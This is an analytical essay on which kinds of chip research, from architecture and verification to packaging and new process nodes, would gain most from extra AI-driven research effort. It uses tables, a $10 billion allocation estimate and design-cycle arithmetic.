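How much an improvement speeds up a chip depends on what limits it. In the language-model example from *Defying Moore*, doubling the memory bandwidth of the 3-nanometre chip makes the program 61% faster, but doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would make it only 7% faster.

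### Five kinds of chip research

The next table applies the test. "Measured" entries come from real chips or layouts, "modelled" and "estimated" ones also depend on assumptions, and "claimed" ones come from companies. The rest are judgments.

| Research on | Performance response | Research response | Thinking share | Delay to a shipped chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats and architecture | 1 for peak speed (by definition); 7% from twice the arithmetic in the example above (modelled) | 0.2 to 0.9 since 2020 (estimated) | High (judgment) | 1 to 3 years (measured, two chips) |
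| RTL and verification | Small (judgment) | Work done 2 to 5 times as fast (claimed) | Nearly all (judgment) | About a year (judgment) |
| Physical design | A few percent of power (measured, nine public cases) | Small for placing blocks (measured) | High, with slow software runs (judgment) | 6 to 12 months (judgment) |
| Packaging and memory | 61% from twice the bandwidth in the same example (modelled) | Unknown; bandwidth has grown about 27% a year (measured) | Medium (judgment) | 2 to 4 years (judgment) |
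| New nodes | 1 for peak speed at a fixed clock (by definition) | 2.9 for logic density (estimated) | Low to medium (judgment) | Over 3 years from an early design kit (measured, one node) |

Architecture has a short delay and a high thinking share, but parts of it have what Cunningham and colleagues call a low ceiling. Their example is that a program already using its hardware at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Instruction overhead and number formats are close to such a limit. Changing how data moves around the chip, which peak speed doesn't measure, probably leaves more room for improvement.

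Wong and colleagues report that verification takes up to 70% of the effort in a chip project, so most of the labour that AI could save is in work with little direct effect on speed. They also report that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%, so the labour needed for each new chip rises by 25% a year and doubles about every three years. If AI made designers four times as productive, growing complexity would cancel the gain in about six years. Automating verification may be necessary just to keep releasing better chips on schedule.

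Improvements in physical design reach products quickly. Work on other parts of the layout may raise performance more than work on placing large blocks, where the measured differences are small.

The packaging and memory row is the least certain. Improvements here greatly speed up the many programs that wait for data, but there is no separate estimate of how much research past gains required. The work also involves heat, materials and assembly, which researchers have to test on real parts.

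New nodes need the most experiments. A material that works in a laboratory may also need a new production method. According to R&D World, laboratory staff can adjust a process by hand over days or weeks, but a factory needs results in seconds, and moving from laboratory to factory often requires a complete redesign.

The table gives averages, and a particular project may have a different bottleneck. The online textbook MLSysBook advises using AI on whatever work is delaying the next decision. The delay may come from slow simulation, immature software or a shortage of verification staff.

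### What $10 billion of extra thinking would buy

The table's research responses don't show that nodes are the better investment, because doubling the research effort on nodes costs far more. The next calculation adds $10 billion worth of thinking to each field, starting from the rough 2021 totals. It uses the 8-bit research response for design, and the thinking shares are guesses.

| | Operations per transistor | Density |
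|---|---|---|
| Past research | $29 billion (Nvidia) | $1,300 billion (whole industry) |
| Doublings of effort from $10 billion | 0.43 | 0.011 |
| Research response | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Thinking share | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gain in peak speed | 27% | 1.3% |

Design's gain is about twenty times density's, but this lead depends heavily on the research totals. Nvidia's total has probably at least doubled since 2021, which would cut design's gain to 14%. If only a fifth of the industry's research concerned density, density's gain would rise to 7%. If we also used the 16-bit research response of 0.2 for design, its gain would fall to 3%, below density's. For buyers who use short number formats, design is probably the better use of a modest amount of extra thinking. For those who need 16-bit arithmetic, the evidence is too weak to say which is better.

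Both figures also concern peak speed. In the memory-limited example, 27% more arithmetic would make the program only 3% faster, but 27% more bandwidth would make it 19% faster. A design team that found ways to fetch less data could therefore speed up such a program more than a team that added matrix units.

### How much time a faster design stage saves

AI can also help by getting each chip to customers sooner. If the stages of a project follow one another, its total length is

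**T = sum of (stage time / speed-up)**

In a hypothetical 18-month chip development cycle, design takes 12 months, and manufacture and testing take six. If AI makes design four times as fast, the cycle takes 12 / 4 + 6 = 9 months.

| Speed-up of design | Design (months) | Manufacture and testing (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 2× | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 4× | 3 | 6 | 9 |
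| 10× | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In this example, making design four times faster only halves the cycle, and no design speed-up can bring it below six months. Unless manufacture and testing also became faster, design would have to take no time at all to meet Chen's forecast of a cycle a third of today's length. Chen says some teams are cutting the wait for test chips from months towards days, but a wafer on an advanced node still spends three to four months in the factory, according to Wong and colleagues. That would leave two to six months for everything else in a project of six to nine months.

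Speeding up only one part of the design stage has even less effect. If writing and checking the RTL took six of the 12 design months and became 50 times as fast, the most Synopsys claims, the whole cycle would still take about 12 months. Doubling the speed of the entire design stage would save about as much time.

In real projects, some stages overlap and some are repeated, which the formula leaves out. Software can be written during layout, for example, and speeding up a stage that nobody is waiting for saves no time. Wong and colleagues write that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and that a new set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars and adds months. If the invented project has to repeat its six months of manufacture and testing, it takes 24 months. Making design four times as fast shortens this to 15 months. Verification that finds enough faults before tape-out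 to avoid the repeat shortens it to 18 months, even if design is no faster. Doing both shortens it to 9 months.

### Why faster cycles need improvements to carry

A shorter cycle raises the pace of progress only if each new chip is better than the last. Suppose a new node arrives every three years and makes chips 1.5 times as fast, and each new chip also gains some speed from its design. An 18-month cycle produces two chips in those three years, and a nine-month cycle produces four.

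| Design gain per chip | Yearly growth, 18-month cycle | Yearly growth, 9-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 30% |
| 1% | 15% | 16% |

If designers already have many good ideas, halving the design cycle lets them ship those ideas sooner and learn from the results. But if most of the gain comes from the node, the extra chips are nearly the same as the old ones, yet customers still have to adapt their software to each one and the company has to pay for new masks. Designers also may not keep finding a 10% gain per chip when they have half as long to look.

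Even without faster growth, a shorter cycle has a one-time benefit because designers can choose memory, number formats and circuits closer to when customers will use the chip. This is useful in AI, where models can change a good deal while a chip is in development.

### The case for design first

The strongest reason to put extra effort into chip design is that results come soon and many attempts require few resources. An AI system can write a circuit, test it in simulation and revise it overnight, much as it does with software. Chip design is also a small field compared with the whole chip industry, so the same number of new researchers, human or automated, would make a larger difference there.

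Better designs also get more out of factories that can't expand quickly. If a chip does 20% more useful work with the same area and memory, every wafer and memory stack provides 20% more computing. Customers benefit as soon as production switches to the new design, and factories need no new lithography machines. A poor idea costs little as long as designers reject it before paying for masks.

This argument is weakest if good ideas are running out, as the trend in 16-bit performance since the A100 suggests. More AI designers might then spend their time finding many small savings in circuits that experts had already optimized. Chen also expects faster design to make shortages of manufacturing capacity appear sooner, and further cuts in design time would then achieve little.

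### The case for nodes and packaging first

A new node or packaging method makes more transistors or bandwidth available to every later design. All of a foundry's customers can use them, including for ideas that nobody had when the research began. Gains from better design are often shorter-lived. A new number format carries over to later chips, but engineers have to redo a layout for each new node, and a circuit that an AI system has tuned for one process may need tuning again.

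The long delay is also a reason to start early. Designers can try a neglected architectural idea in the next product, but hiring more people later can't make up for three lost years of node development. The AI chips of the early 2030s will depend on transistors, memory and packages that researchers are testing now. Private companies may also spend too little on this work, because much of the benefit goes to their customers and other industries.

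A new node improves performance less than it used to, and its extra arithmetic capacity is wasted if memory can't supply data fast enough. Extra AI labour would also do little to speed up the development of new nodes if laboratories mainly lack test wafers and machine time. Packaging and memory research is more likely to raise performance within a few years, because it addresses the wait for data that already limits many programs.

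The choice therefore depends partly on when the faster chip is needed. Research that starts now on a new node will come too late for a chip due in 2028, but better architecture, more thorough verification and, with luck, faster memory could still help. For chips due in 2033, node research has time to produce results, and today's ideas for number formats and matrix units may already be in every product.
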